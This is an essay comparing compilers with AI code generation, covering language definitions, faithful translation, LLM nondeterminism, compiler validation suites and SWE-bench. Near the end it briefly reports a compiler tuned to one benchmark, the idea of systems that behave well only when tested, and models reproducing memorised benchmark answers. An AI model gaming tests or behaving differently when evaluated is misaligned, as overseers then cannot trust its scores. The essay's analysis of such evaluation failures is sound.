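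For the next system, Multics, Corbató's team chose the language PL/I, and he reported the results in March 1968 at one of the seminars that Logicon recorded. Less than 10 percent of the source was in machine code. The best compiled code was two to three times worse than the best hand code in time, and roughly so in space. A good system programmer's first attempt was perhaps five to ten times worse.

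Backus had feared that FORTRAN would fail if its programs ran half as fast as hand-written ones. Multics could tolerate a larger slowdown because a supervisor takes only part of a computer's time, between 10 and 50 percent by Corbató's estimate. A version that took two and a half times as long as a hand-written supervisor would add 15 seconds if the original used 10 seconds in every 100, and 75 if it used 50. Most of the code also ran rarely. Corbató still warned that the system could fail if code in the wrong places ran five or ten times slower, and the team later restricted itself to a subset of PL/I that compiled into efficient code.

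In return, the programmers could redesign their programs quickly. One of them reworked the code that managed the high-speed drum, a storage device, in less than a month and cut it from 50,000 words to 10,000, though without fully checking it. Two others halved an input and output control program of about 65,000 words in less than two months, and key parts of it ran five to ten times faster. Nobody tried the same redesigns in assembly, and Corbató thought almost any compiler might have helped as much. Still, gains of this size could outweigh the inefficiency of a poor compiler's code.

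Portability was another reason to leave assembly. Corbató said that rewriting Multics for a different machine would have been hard but better than starting again, and he saw no progress "until we stop killing off our system children." Unix is a clearer example. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie first wrote it in assembly, then rewrote it in C in 1973. The new version was about a third larger, which they accepted because it was much easier to understand and change. Within a few years, programmers had moved it to a computer with a quite different design.

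### Small machines and games

Programmers relied on assembly language for early small machines, as they had for early large ones. The Atari 2600, a game console released in 1977, had 128 bytes of working memory. Its games had to produce the television picture line by line, so programmers had to track how long each instruction took. Ordinary high-level languages had no way to specify that timing.

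Compilers for personal computers could also be weaker than those for larger machines. An article in MacTech compared programs before and after the author had optimized the source by hand. The difference was 27 to 30 percent with Apple's Macintosh compilers but 15 percent on a VAX minicomputer, whose compiler had apparently already done more of the optimization. The author then disassembled the Macintosh programs to see why, and warned readers not to take compiler optimizations for granted.

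More memory and faster processors gradually removed the need for assembly, and companies that wanted to sell a game on several machines had a reason to avoid it. id Software wrote most of *Doom* (1993) in C and kept assembly for a few drawing routines. Chris Sawyer was unusual in still writing nearly all of *RollerCoaster Tycoon* (1999) in assembly.

### Keeping a way out

Programmers could try a compiler without depending on it completely, because they could replace any code that disappointed them. One way was to edit the symbolic output that Backus and colleagues had planned for the first FORTRAN, but anyone who later changed the FORTRAN source had to redo the edits.

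Backus and Heising explain that with the first FORTRAN system, an application practically had to be all FORTRAN or none. FORTRAN II removed this restriction by compiling subprograms separately. Programmers could write some in FORTRAN and others in symbolic machine code, and a loader joined them by name. The assembly routines stayed intact when the rest of the program changed.

FORTRAN III, which reached about 20 installations from the winter of 1958–59, let programmers write 704 instructions between FORTRAN statements and use FORTRAN variables in them. These instructions tied a program to the 704, and FORTRAN III went out of use with that machine. Many C compilers later offered the same facility, called inline assembly. The Multics team could still write any critical module in machine code, but Corbató compared doing so to "parachuting out of an airplane", because the team could then no longer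 easily redesign that module.

People can also replace parts of an AI-generated program by hand, but they first have to find the parts that are wrong.

### How programmers stopped reading object code

The preliminary operator's manual for the first FORTRAN compiler listed 32 pages of error stops, many with instructions to get off the machine, correct the formula and start again. If a program compiled but gave wrong answers, a programmer could print the contents of storage and work backwards from them to the mistake. One CDC 6600 user recalls, in a post titled *C code .vs. Assembly code for Microcontrollers/DSPs ?*, reading such printouts for colleagues and writing down roughly what the faulty FORTRAN must look like. This worked with RUN, the simpler of the machine's two FORTRAN compilers. The other, FTN, rearranged programs so thoroughly that the method must have been much harder to use.

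Better error messages removed some of the need for assembly language. In 1957, IBM planned clearer error messages for FORTRAN II. At the University of North Carolina, Frederick Brooks's students built a program that checked PL/I statements for mistakes as the user typed them. But the first Multics compiler originally had only one error message, "ERROR", and expert programmers put up with it.

Teaching also changed. Brooks had believed that students should learn machine language before a high-level language, but by December 1967 he had "completely switched". His department taught PL/I to about 530 beginners in 1966–67 and left machine language to the second term. Students who stopped after one term could write programs but could not have checked the compiler's output.

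Programmers still needed a way to find out why a program had failed. In 1974 Knuth was looking forward to systems that would let them debug an optimized program in a high-level language. By the 1980s, debuggers such as dbx and GDB could show the source line at which a program had stopped. The compiler records which instructions came from which line, and the debugger looks up the current instruction in that record. Optimization can still make the displayed line jump about or hide the value of a variable. Programmers still read object code when they suspected the compiler or wanted more speed, but they no longer had to read it to find their own ordinary mistakes.

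A comparable tool for AI-generated code would have to trace a failure back to the request. That is much harder when the request didn't specify what the program should do in the case that failed.

### Where hand-written assembly survives

Video software still contains a lot of assembly because it repeats small operations on enormous numbers of pixels. In July 2025 FFmpeg's developers, who maintain a widely used collection of video tools, reported that a function that checks the range of color values in a picture ran about 100 times as fast in hand-written assembly as in C. That figure applies only to this function, not to FFmpeg as a whole.

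Such a gain comes mostly from instructions that handle many values at once. The assembly version used instructions that can process 64 one-byte values together. A speedup of more than 64 suggests that the C version was inefficient in other ways too, so the comparison probably overstates assembly's advantage. Compilers can convert simple loops to these instructions automatically, but only when they can prove that the result will be the same for every input the language allows. They often can't if a loop might stop early or two tables might overlap in memory. A programmer who knows that the tables never overlap can use the instructions anyway.

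Cryptographers use assembly only partly for speed. If a program takes slightly longer when a bit of a secret key is 1, an attacker may be able to work out the key by timing it. Cryptographers therefore write code that performs the same steps whatever the key is, but a compiler may replace those steps with a branch that is faster for some keys. In 2024 the researcher Antoon Purnal found that some versions of the Clang compiler did this to the standard C code for Kyber, a new encryption scheme, and he recovered a secret key in less than ten minutes. Clang had not broken the rules of C, which don't cover how long a calculation should take. Cryptographers write such routines in assembly so that they choose the instructions themselves and the compiler can't add a branch.

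## Language definitions, determinism and faithful translation

The branch that Clang added to the Kyber code did not count as a miscompilation, because C's written definition does not specify timing. In the early 1950s, a programmer with a similar complaint had no written definition to consult. The only full account of what a translating program should do was usually the program itself, so programmers had little basis for calling its output wrong.

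### From a manual to a standard

IBM (1956) issued a 51-page FORTRAN manual six months before the first FORTRAN compiler. It covers 32 types of statement and includes a short set of rules from which a reader can derive every permitted expression. For example, A\*\*B means A to the power B, but A\*\*B\*\*C breaks the rules, so a programmer has to add parentheses to show which power comes first. The manual also defines what statements do. If B is 3.569, the statement I = B stores 3 in I, not 4, so a user who found a 4 there would know that the compiler was at fault.

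The manual contradicted itself in places. According to one chapter, A\*B/C means (A\*B)/C. According to a later chapter, the compiler would reorder multiplications and divisions when this saved references to storage. Suppose A, B and C are all 10³⁰. Multiplying first gives 10⁶⁰, far above the 704's limit of about 10³⁸, while (A/C)\*B gives 10³⁰. With one compiler for one machine, a programmer could find out which result to expect by running the program.

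ALGOL needed a definition that did not depend on any one compiler, because American and European committees designed it for many machines and many compilers. The ACM (1958), the American computing society, wanted simple rules that completely determined the meaning of every statement the grammar allowed. In *The syntax and semantics of the proposed international algebraic language*, Backus (1959) explained that for different compilers to agree, they needed a precise description of which strings of symbols are legal programs and a precise meaning for each legal program. No machine-independent language had either, except implicitly in a finished compiler. He warned that without them, people might spend many man-years on compilers whose output did not reliably match. He had finished only the grammar in time for his paper.

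Naur, Backus and colleagues (1960), in *Report on the Algorithmic Language ALGOL 60*, used his notation with small changes. It builds each kind of expression out of simpler ones:

`<unsigned integer> ::= <digit> | <unsigned integer><digit>`

The vertical bar means "or". So 7 is an unsigned integer, and therefore 70 is one, and therefore 704 is one. A program can apply such rules to decide whether a text is legal ALGOL.

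The ALGOL 60 report still defined meanings in English. Some gaps were deliberate. Zero to the power zero, for example, is "undefined", and anyone running a program in which it might occur has to specify separately what should happen. Other gaps were oversights or disagreements. De Beer lists five problems that remained after a 1962 meeting in Rome, including functions with side effects. Suppose x is 1, and a function F returns 5 but also changes x to 10. Then x + F is 6 if the computer looks up x first and 15 if it runs F first. *The remaining trouble spots in ALGOL 60* (Knuth, 1967) still listed ambiguities four years after the revised report.

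The American Standards Association's *American Standard FORTRAN* (1966) made side effects the programmer's responsibility. A function was not allowed to change anything else in the expression that used it. If it did, the standard provided no interpretation, and a compiler could handle the expression in any way. The standard also provided no interpretation for a loop such as DO 5 J = 1, N when N was zero, because the starting value was not allowed to exceed the final one. Many compilers ran such a loop once. The next standard, FORTRAN 77, specified that it should not run at all.

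Compiler writers also settled a lot by talking to each other. The standards committee set up its FORTRAN group in May 1962, according to *History and summary of FORTRAN standardization development for the ASA*. The group's members controlled the compilers that various companies were then writing, and put agreed changes into them almost immediately. But outsiders could check a compiler against the text of the standard. A compiler conformed if it accepted at least the forms in the standard and interpreted them as specified. By 1972, the British Computer Society Fortran Specialist Group knew of two American collections of programs for testing this.

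### Faithfulness as containment

Let S be a source program and T the object code that a compiler makes from it. For an input x, let Allowed(S, x) be the set of behaviors that the language definition permits, and let Actual(T, x) be the set of behaviors that the object code can produce. The translation is faithful if

Actual(T, x) ⊆ Allowed(S, x) for every input x,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". "Behavior" covers only what the definition covers, which in C includes a program's output but not its running time. That is why Clang's extra branch passes.

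The condition requires containment rather than equality because a definition often permits several results, and a compiler has to deliver only one of them. Under the 1966 standard, a FORTRAN compiler may rearrange a sum as ordinary algebra allows, as long as it respects the parentheses. The order can matter because computers round their results. Suppose a program computes A + B + C, where A is 1, B is 10²⁰ and C is −10²⁰. On a machine that keeps eight digits, adding A and B first loses the 1 and gives 0, while adding B and C first gives 1. The standard allows both answers, so a compiler that produces either is faithful, and one that produces 2 is not. A programmer who needs the 1 can write A + (B + C), so that 0 is no longer allowed.

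C's undefined behavior is a harder case. Where C calls the behavior of an operation undefined, it permits anything at all, so no object code can fail the test from that point on. Adding 1 to the largest signed integer is such an operation. On most current machines the largest `int` is 2,147,483,647, and the hardware's addition would wrap round to a large negative number. A programmer might therefore guard against overflow by testing whether n + 1 < n. A compiler can reason as follows:

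1. If n is below the maximum, n + 1 is greater than n, and the test is false.
2. If n is at the maximum, C permits any behavior, including treating the test as false.
3. So the test can count as false for every n, and the guard can go.

The translation is faithful, and the guard has disappeared in the only case for which the programmer wrote it.

This kind of reasoning opened a security hole in Linux that was discovered in 2009. A network driver used a pointer before checking whether it was null (pointed to nothing). Using a null pointer is undefined in C, so the GCC compiler assumed the pointer was not null and removed the check. A user with an ordinary account could exploit this to take over the machine. The kernel's developers fixed the driver and began compiling with an option that keeps such checks. GCC and Clang have a similar option that makes signed addition wrap around on overflow.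 In effect, these options change the language definition by allowing fewer behaviors.

Three translations that Trail of Bits, a security company, counted as flawed are faithful by the containment test. The company asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a C function that returns n + 1 into Python, and all three wrote a Python function that returns n + 1. Trail of Bits says the models missed a change of meaning, because Python's integers grow as needed and never overflow. But the two functions agree for every n below the maximum `int`, and at the maximum C permits any behavior, including returning Python's larger integer. A developer who relied on the C function wrapping around would lose that behavior in Python, but a new version of a C compiler could change that behavior too. Translating the Python function into the C one would be an error, because Python guarantees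 that 2,147,483,647 + 1 is 2,147,483,648, which a C `int` cannot hold.

### Determinism is a different property

Arguments about whether language models resemble compilers tend to treat several properties as one.

| Property | Question | Compiler | Language model given a request in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Does the same input always give the same output? | Usually | Not by default |
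| Faithfulness | Does the output behave only as the definition allows? | Yes, apart from bugs | There is no definition to check against |
| Underspecification | Would programs with different behavior satisfy the request? | Only where the definition leaves results open | Nearly always |
| Sensitivity to wording | Can a small change of wording change what the program does? | Yes, in ways the definition determines | Yes, in ways that no document determines |

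A deterministic translator can still be useless. If it turns every plus sign into a subtraction, it will always translate X = A + B into a program that stores −1 in X when A is 2 and B is 3.

Vando's *Nondeterminism's not the problem* gives the example of a compiler that picks registers at random. Compiling the same source twice would almost certainly give different object code, but both versions would do what the source requires. The first FORTRAN compiler came close to this, because its choice of index registers depended partly on random numbers. With different numbers it might have chosen different registers, but the programs would still have given the right answers.

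Compilers can be extremely sensitive to wording. FORTRAN ignored blanks, so typing a period instead of the comma in `DO 5 J = 1, 10` replaced the loop with a legal statement that stored 1.10 in a variable called `DO5J`. But a programmer could work this out from IBM's manual, and could also learn from it that adding blanks or comments changes nothing. No manual guarantees that an AI model will produce the same program when someone changes "sort the customers" to "put the customers in order".

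### The objection that models are not deterministic

In its simplest form the objection runs:

1. Compilers are deterministic.
2. Programmers can leave compiler output unread because compilers are deterministic.
3. Language models are not deterministic.
4. So programmers cannot leave a model's output unread.

The first premise is nearly true. Vando points out that real compilers easily become nondeterministic, for instance by accident, and that almost nobody minds. The third is true of models as people normally use them, though engineers can change that. The argument fails at the second premise. Users of the random-register compiler would have no more reason to read its output than users of any other compiler, even though it is not deterministic. The plus-to-minus translator is deterministic, but its users would need to read all of its output.

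Trail of Bits makes a better version of the argument by combining determinism with what it calls semantic preservation, which is roughly faithfulness. A compiler may choose registers and rearrange loops, but if it changes what the program does, it has a bug. A request to "add error handling to this function" has no fixed meaning. A model might catch exceptions, validate the inputs, return error codes or write to a log, and it might choose differently next time. The problem is mostly the ambiguity of the request, since even a model that always chose logging would be no help to somebody who wanted the inputs validated.

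In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar replies that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. He recommends clear specifications, tests and feedback, including from people, and points out that programmers already deal with nondeterminism. A garbage collector, which reclaims memory a program no longer needs, runs at unpredictable times. Threads, the parts of a program that run concurrently, execute in an unpredictable order.

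The garbage collector is a good example, but it supports Haldar's case less than he thinks. Programmers tolerate its timing because its behavior varies only within known limits, and it must never reclaim memory that the program can still reach. Threads have rules too, and programs that break them fail in ways that are notoriously hard to reproduce. Haldar is right that tests and specifications can set limits on a model's output, but somebody has to write them for each program. He considers checking especially easy in programming because one can run the code and compare the result with what one intended, but that works only to the extent that people have decided what they intended.

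Keles imagines a model that never makes anything up and always returns a plausible implementation of what the user asked for. Asked for a note-taking app, it might build something like Notion, Evernote or Apple Notes, choosing the data model, error handling and security measures itself. Each choice might be reasonable and still be wrong for this user, who may only find out much later. Keles doesn't blame the model for this. People have always written vague requirements, but programmers had to face many of the open questions when they turned those requirements into code, whereas a model can settle them without anyone noticing.

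Eline has a different objection, about repair. When someone reports a bug in GCC or Clang, the developers can find the faulty code, correct it and add a test so that the bug doesn't return. Nobody can reliably do the same with a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Users can correct the program the model wrote and add a test for it, but this protects only that program, whereas a repair to Clang protects everyone who compiles with the new version.

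### Making a model repeat itself

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software normally picks among them partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature. At temperature 0 it always takes the likeliest token, so one would expect the same prompt to give the same text. In practice it often doesn't, for a reason that Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced in September 2025:

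1. A server processes requests from many users together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is.
2. To run fast, the software divides up its long sums differently for different batch sizes, so it adds the same numbers in a different order.
3. Rounding then gives slightly different totals, just as it gave A + B + C two answers in FORTRAN.
4. Where two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one comes first, and the rest of the text follows from that choice.

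The company prompted one model, Qwen3-235B, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers used the same order of addition for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

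Repeatable answers took longer to produce. With a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the ordinary software and 55 seconds on the first repeatable version. One improvement cut that to 42 seconds, still about 60 percent longer than the ordinary software took. The engineers had not tried hard to optimize the repeatable version, so the gap could well shrink.

One question about a physicist cannot show how often generated code would vary, but the cause of the variation does not depend on the subject. Vando, who ran a short script twice at temperature 0, got the same sentence both times because it was only a few dozen words long and two runs would seldom reveal a difference that occurred in 8 cases out of 1,000.

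Repeatable output would let a developer reproduce a strange result or confirm that a given prompt and model had produced a given file. For a coding agent, everything it reads, including files and test results, would also have to be the same. The guarantee holds only while nothing changes. Thinking Machines notes that different hardware or software versions can still give different results, and O'Reilly observed in 2024 that a temperature of 0 does not help once someone rewords the prompt or the provider updates the model.

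A repeatable answer can still be wrong. The outputs in the experiment first differed over whether Feynman was born in Queens or New York City, and both are true because Queens is part of the city. If the model had generated "Boston" instead, the repaired software would have repeated that error 1,000 times.

### Sort the customers by name

Suppose a company's customers include adams, Evans, another Evans, Évora, Zhou and one whose name is missing. Someone asks a coding agent to "sort the customers by name". The shortest Python program for this compares characters by their code numbers. E is 69, Z is 90, a is 97 and É is 201, so the order is Evans, Evans, Zhou, adams, Évora. Most readers of an English list would expect adams first and Évora next to Evans. If the missing name is stored as None, Python's usual marker for "no value", the program stops with an error instead.

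| Choice left open | Reasonable or likely results | A way to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower case | adams comes first, or after Zhou | A test that expects adams before Evans |
| Accents | Évora comes before Zhou, or after it | A specification that names the alphabetical rules of a particular language |
| Equal names | The two Evanses keep their old order, or may change places | A rule that the lower customer number comes first |
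| Missing names | They come first, come last, drop out, or stop the program | A type that marks the name as optional, plus a rule for where such customers go |

These choices alone allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 different programs. A programming language's definition can leave the same kind of gap. For example, the 1966 FORTRAN standard lists the characters that a program may contain, but their order in the list does not imply a sorting order.

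Tests, types and specifications close the gaps in different ways. A test settles only the cases it contains, so a program that puts Évora last could still pass a test that sorts adams, Evans and Zhou. A type can force the programmer or the agent to make a decision, but doesn't determine what they decide. In a language such as Swift, code that compares optional names as if they were always present will not compile, but someone still has to choose where to sort the missing names. A specification can cover every case, including ones nobody thought to test.

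For this request it could be quite short. Give each customer a key with three parts: 0 if the name is present and 1 if it is missing, then the name under English alphabetical rules with case ignored, then the customer number. Compare keys by the first part, and use each later part only to break ties. The output must satisfy two conditions:

1. It contains exactly the customers in the input, each once.
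2. No customer's key is greater than the key of the customer that follows.

Without condition 1, a program that returned an empty list would pass. If every customer number is different, exactly one list satisfies both conditions. If the sort key omitted the number, three customers called Evans could appear in any of six orders, and a faithful program could return any of them. The conditions define a set of allowed results that the program must stay within, so the containment test for compilers now applies to AI-generated code as well.

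Trail of Bits describes a failure caused by letter case in file names. A developer ran Vendetect, the company's tool for finding copied code, on a collection that included two files whose names differed only in the case of the first letter. macOS normally treats such names as the same, so the version-control program Git reported an error and Vendetect crashed. Claude attributed the crash to a fault in one of Vendetect's functions and rewrote that function. The new version didn't crash, but it no longer produced results. It failed the tool's existing tests, and the reviewer then found the real cause. The tests didn't cover file names, but they did check the tool's intended behavior.

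### Specifications as the source

If a specification can define the boundary, developers might keep it as the source and let a model regenerate the code whenever the specification changes, as a compiler regenerates object code. Haldar's *LLMs are compilers* had already described the prompt as a higher-level language and the code as its output. In 2025 several companies released tools for what they called spec-driven development, including Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit. With most of these tools, the developer and the model write a specification first, and the code remains in use afterwards. Another tool, from the startup Tessl, came closer to Haldar's description in that it could mark a file as generated from its specification and not to be edited.

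Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks tried all three in the autumn of 2025. Kiro turned a small bug into four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. With Spec Kit, the agent mistook notes about existing classes for a new specification and created duplicates of them. Tessl produced different code when she ran it several times on the same specification, but the code became more repeatable when she made the specification more precise. This was one person's experience on small tasks, and models have improved a great deal since. Better models should make fewer mistakes like the duplicated classes, but their code will still vary where a specification permits more than one behavior, because any of those behaviors satisfies the specification.

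That variation matters more when developers regenerate code than when they edit it. Suppose the customer program happens to leave customers with the same name in their original order, and the accounts department comes to depend on this. The order will probably survive as long as people or agents only make small edits. A program regenerated from a specification that doesn't mention ties may change the order, even though both versions are faithful to the specification. C programmers had the same problem when a new compiler treated overflow differently.

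The C compiler that Nicholas Carlini's Claude agents built in early 2026 shows how much a good specification can help. C has a detailed written standard, large collections of test programs, and existing compilers that the agents could compare with their own. This fits Keles's expectation that people who can specify a program will be able to have it built. But few projects start with anything like C's standard, which took decades of work and serves every C program. A company that wants a new ordering system has to write a specification for that one program, and will probably discover many of the gaps only when customers start using the system.

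Vando adds that if people give their prompts exact meanings, the prompts begin to look like a programming language and lose the convenience of English. A model would also need some outside check that its output respected those meanings, perhaps a proof in a language such as Lean. The sorting example suggests that some of the convenience could remain. Its specification states what the list must look like and leaves the method to the model, so it is shorter than many programs that would satisfy it. A specification for a whole application may save less, since much of the code consists of small decisions about what users should see, and settling all of them could make the specification about as long as the program.

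## Validation suites for compilers and benchmarks for AI

A written standard gives a buyer grounds to complain about a compiler only if somebody checks the compiler against it, and in the 1960s hardly anyone did. Baird and Oliver recall in *Programming Language Standards* that COBOL compiler writers broke the language's rules at will or implemented only part of a statement. They had an excuse, since the committee in charge of COBOL changed its specification many times a year, but the compilers they built from the same document were incompatible.

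This was a particular problem for the US government. Its purchasing rules could force an agency to replace an old computer with one from a different manufacturer, and agencies also shared programs and used each other's machines as backup. Baird and Oliver worked for the Navy, which tried to solve the problem with test programs.

### Conformance as a condition of sale

In January 1963 a COBOL standards group took on the job of writing test problems for compilers. In 1967 the Air Force ordered a testing system, which its Electronic Systems Division documented in *User's Manual COBOL Compiler Validation System* (1970), and the Navy began its own tests under Captain Grace Hopper. By December 1969 the Navy had 55 test programs, about 18,000 lines, that could test the full standard. A year later the Defense Department asked the Navy to combine the best of both systems. The National Bureau of Standards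 (NBS) then made the Navy responsible for testing COBOL compilers for the whole government, and the Federal COBOL Compiler Testing Service did the work.

Two federal rules gave the tests force. FIPS 21, a Federal Information Processing Standard of March 1972, adopted the national COBOL standard for the federal government. A purchasing regulation of November 1975 required every compiler entering the federal inventory to go through validation, and gave the vendor 12 months to correct any deviation.

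NBS wrote the FORTRAN tests itself. Betty Holberton, one of the six original programmers of the ENIAC computer, and Elizabeth Parker published them in 1974. NIST's *FORTRAN Test Programs*, a history by the agency that NBS later became, discusses why the two did not have a skilled programmer read each compiler instead. Nobody knew how long that would take, and the verdict would depend on the reader, so it could hardly be official. With test programs, every vendor's compiler faced the same checks. Holberton and Parker also tested basic features before advanced ones, which made the cause of a failure easier to find.

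Brian Wichmann and Arthur Sale wrote a validation suite for Pascal that included incorrect programs, to test whether a compiler would reject them. Pascal News' *Special Issue on the Pascal Validation Suite* (1979) printed more than 100 pages of the suite's test programs, along with four sample reports on compilers.

The strictest rule applied to Ada, a language that the Defense Department had commissioned. According to the *Programming Languages and Database Language SQL Validated Processor List* (Kailey, 1991), an Ada compiler earned a certificate only if it passed every applicable test. COBOL compilers could stay on that list for a year with known faults, and several from IBM and Hewlett-Packard did. If a compiler did not meet the requirements, the government could reject the bid or, if the vendor had already won the contract, declare the vendor in default. Some contracts let a bidder qualify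 with a letter showing that it had scheduled a test.

By October 1991 the program also covered databases, graphics and operating-system interfaces. *Validated Products List* (Kailey, 1991) names testing organizations in Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Japan.

### One validation, step by step

In April 1978 the Navy's testers reported on IBM's OS/VS COBOL compiler, which they had run on a large IBM 370/168. The Federal COBOL Compiler Testing Service's *Validation Summary Report* (1978) describes the procedure:

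1. A control program prepared the tests for IBM's system, filling in details such as IBM's names for tapes and printers.
2. The testers compiled and ran each test program. Every program contained many tests and printed whether the compiler had passed them.
3. If the compiler rejected some of the code, or the program crashed, they deleted the test responsible and ran the rest again.
4. They repeated the whole set with the compiler's optimization switched on. It made no difference to the results.
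5. They exchanged magnetic tapes with a different computer to see whether each could read the other's data. They could not do the same with punched cards, because the site had no equipment for them.
6. They matched each failure to the feature concerned and its page in the standard, and counted a fault once even if several programs had exposed it.

IBM's compiler got one feature of COBOL wrong. MOVE copies a value into a variable, and ALL repeats a piece of text to fill the space. A test moved ALL 'ABC123' into a numeric variable with two digits before the decimal point and three after it. The testers expected 23.000 and got 00.000. The compiler had printed a message saying that the text did not belong in a numeric field and that it was substituting zero. Probably few customers wanted to store letters in a numeric variable, but the testers read the standard as giving the statement a meaning,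 which the compiler had not followed.

The other 31 discrepancies concerned warnings. Federal COBOL had four levels, for computers of different sizes, and a compiler had to include an option to warn programmers when they used features above a chosen level. IBM's compiler often failed to give these warnings. When set to the lowest level, for example, it did not warn about OPEN, READ and WRITE statements for kinds of file that this level did not include.

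The Navy removed some very ordinary statements from the suite: every COMPUTE statement, and every IF statement that contained an arithmetic expression. NBS had ruled that vendors could decide how many digits to keep in the middle of a calculation, so compilers could give different results for the same expression and still meet the standard. The suite therefore had no single correct answer to check those results against.

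The results applied only to this version of the compiler, on this computer and operating system. The Navy warned that untested options could make the compiler violate the standard, and the government did not guarantee that the report was accurate or complete.

Certificates came to cover more than the release and machine tested. The General Services Administration's *Certificate of Validation* (1986), issued to the supercomputer maker Cray on October 7, certified a compiler on one model and on several others where it gave identical results. It also covered any later release until the certificate expired on November 1, 1987, so a customer could buy a certified release that no tester had run. One condition was that no error from an earlier validation still appeared. The form describes the product as a COBOL compiler but names CFT, Cray's FORTRAN compiler.

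### What a pass left open

None of this measured efficiency, so a compiler could pass every test and still produce the slow code that programmers had expected of FORTRAN.

Petrick and Yanke (1989) show in *An Analysis of "The Definition of a Production Quality Ada Compiler"* how much two validated compilers could differ. They worked for the Aerospace Corporation, which advised the Air Force and had drawn up 144 requirements for a compiler that a serious project could use, 14 of them essential. On the same VAX computer, Digital's compiler failed one essential requirement, for compilation speed. Telesoft's failed six: both requirements for compilation speed, and those for object code speed, object code size, the compiler's error rate and field testing. With all 144 requirements weighted by importance, Digital's compiler scored 88 percent and Telesoft's 67. The testers chose the weights themselves,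 and both vendors were still improving their products, but a validation certificate alone would not have shown a buyer any difference between the two compilers.

Users also found plain errors. In an online argument in the 1990s, Cordes, a Lockheed programmer, complained of writing safety-critical code with validated compilers that generated bad code for some of Ada's simpler features. Garlington, also at Lockheed, had looked for any measurement of how well the Ada suite met its stated goal of promoting portable software, and found none. It seemed to him that the suite's purpose was essentially to pass the tests. Robert Dewar, who developed Ada compilers at New York University, replied that validation did measure some kinds of quality, such as whether a compiler covered the whole language and got its trickier rules right. But it did not guarantee quality, because a compiler could conform perfectly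 and still have limits on program size that made it useless.

Dewar was right about what the suite could do, but I think the users had the stronger practical argument. They expected a certificate only to make bad code for simple features unlikely, and nobody had measured whether it did.

Vendors wrote their compilers to pass the tests. The Navy sold its suite to anyone for $550 or $880, depending on the customer, according to the Federal COBOL Compiler Testing Service's *COBOL Compiler Validation System*, a 1977 catalogue entry, so a developer could run the tests in-house and fix whatever failed. Shapiro recalls in *COBOL compilers* that federal testers found only four problems in a compiler he had worked on, though he had written just one COBOL program before joining the project.

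Working to the tests is different from building a compiler that recognizes them and behaves well only when it is being tested. There seems to be no documented case of a vendor building such a compiler for the federal suites, but it has happened with speed tests. In February 2024 SPEC, an industry body that runs processor benchmarks, ruled that an Intel compiler had applied an optimization that relied on advance knowledge of one benchmark program and was of little use elsewhere. The ruling affected more than 2,600 published results.

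Conformance tests gave vendors less reason to use that sort of trick. A vendor who learned from the test program that MOVE ALL should produce 23.000 would normally fix how its compiler handled the MOVE statement, and every customer would get the fix.

### The end of the federal program

NIST's *Notice of Termination of Validation Services for Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (1997) announced that testing for SQL, the database language, would end on July 1, and asked for comments on ending the services for COBOL, FORTRAN and C as well. Because of the comments, NIST's *Notice of Delayed Termination of Validation Services for Federal Information Processing Standards* (1997) extended those three services until September 30, 1998, so that companies or other agencies could set up their own. NIST wanted to develop tests for new technologies instead of running a testing service for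 old ones.

NIST also charged vendors for validation, and The Shape of Code's *Compiler validation used to be a big thing* (2019) attributes the closure to a shortage of vendors willing to pay. At its peak, the list ran to nearly 150 pages and covered almost 1,000 products, not all of them compilers. Then many computer manufacturers went out of business in the 1990s, and one company, Micro Focus, came to dominate COBOL. Fewer compilers meant fewer disagreements between them, which had been the original reason for testing.

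Ada's validation program moved to an industry group, the Ada Resource Association, as Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998) reported. A former head of that office objected that the Defense Department had an interest in validating the compilers itself. Most other languages got no official replacement. Companies sell test suites for C, and compiler developers run their own tests. Some developers still use the government's suites. The COBOLworx developers, who were adding COBOL to the GCC family of compilers, ran 93 of the federal suite's 95 programs for the core of the language and passed all 4,381 tests. They skipped the other two programs because those tested features already obsolete in 1985.

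Programmers kept trusting compilers after the certificates expired. By then most used a few compilers shared with millions of other people, and the suites had already provided much of their benefit by getting vendors to agree on what the language meant.

### The same points for coding benchmarks

AI developers have benchmarks instead of a validation service. The best known for coding, SWE-bench, uses problems that users reported in open-source Python projects and that programmers later fixed. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and tries to fix the problem itself. The benchmark then runs tests on the model's code, including tests that came with the original fix. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that programmers had screened for fairness, and most AI companies came to quote their models' scores on it.

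| | Federal COBOL validation | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| What settles the right answer | A published standard, with a committee to interpret it | The tests that came with one programmer's fix |
| Secrecy | None: anyone could buy the tests | None: the fixes and tests are public |
| Expiry | Normally a year | None |
| Who runs the tests | A government office or recognized laboratory | Usually the model's developer |
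| Consequence of failure | Possible loss of federal sales | A lower score |

Without a standard, it is harder to settle whether a test is wrong. If IBM thought a COBOL test was wrong, it could point to a page of the standard and ask the committee for a ruling. A SWE-bench task has only the user's report, which may leave many details unspecified. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, explaining that its staff had reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found that at least 59 percent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Those were about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. In one of them, from the code checker Pylint, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the report did not mention.

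Tests can also be too lenient. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote additional tests for SWE-bench tasks and found 345 faulty solutions that had passed the original tests.

Publishing the tests causes more problems for AI benchmarks than it did for compiler validation suites. A COBOL compiler that is changed to pass a test of the MOVE statement can then carry out that statement, which is what the customer wants. But when a model fixes an old Pylint bug in a benchmark, the fix itself isn't useful, because the bug has already been fixed. The benchmark score is useful only for predicting how the model will do on people's own tasks, and that prediction is unreliable if the model learned the answers during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some benchmark tasks or their original fixes.

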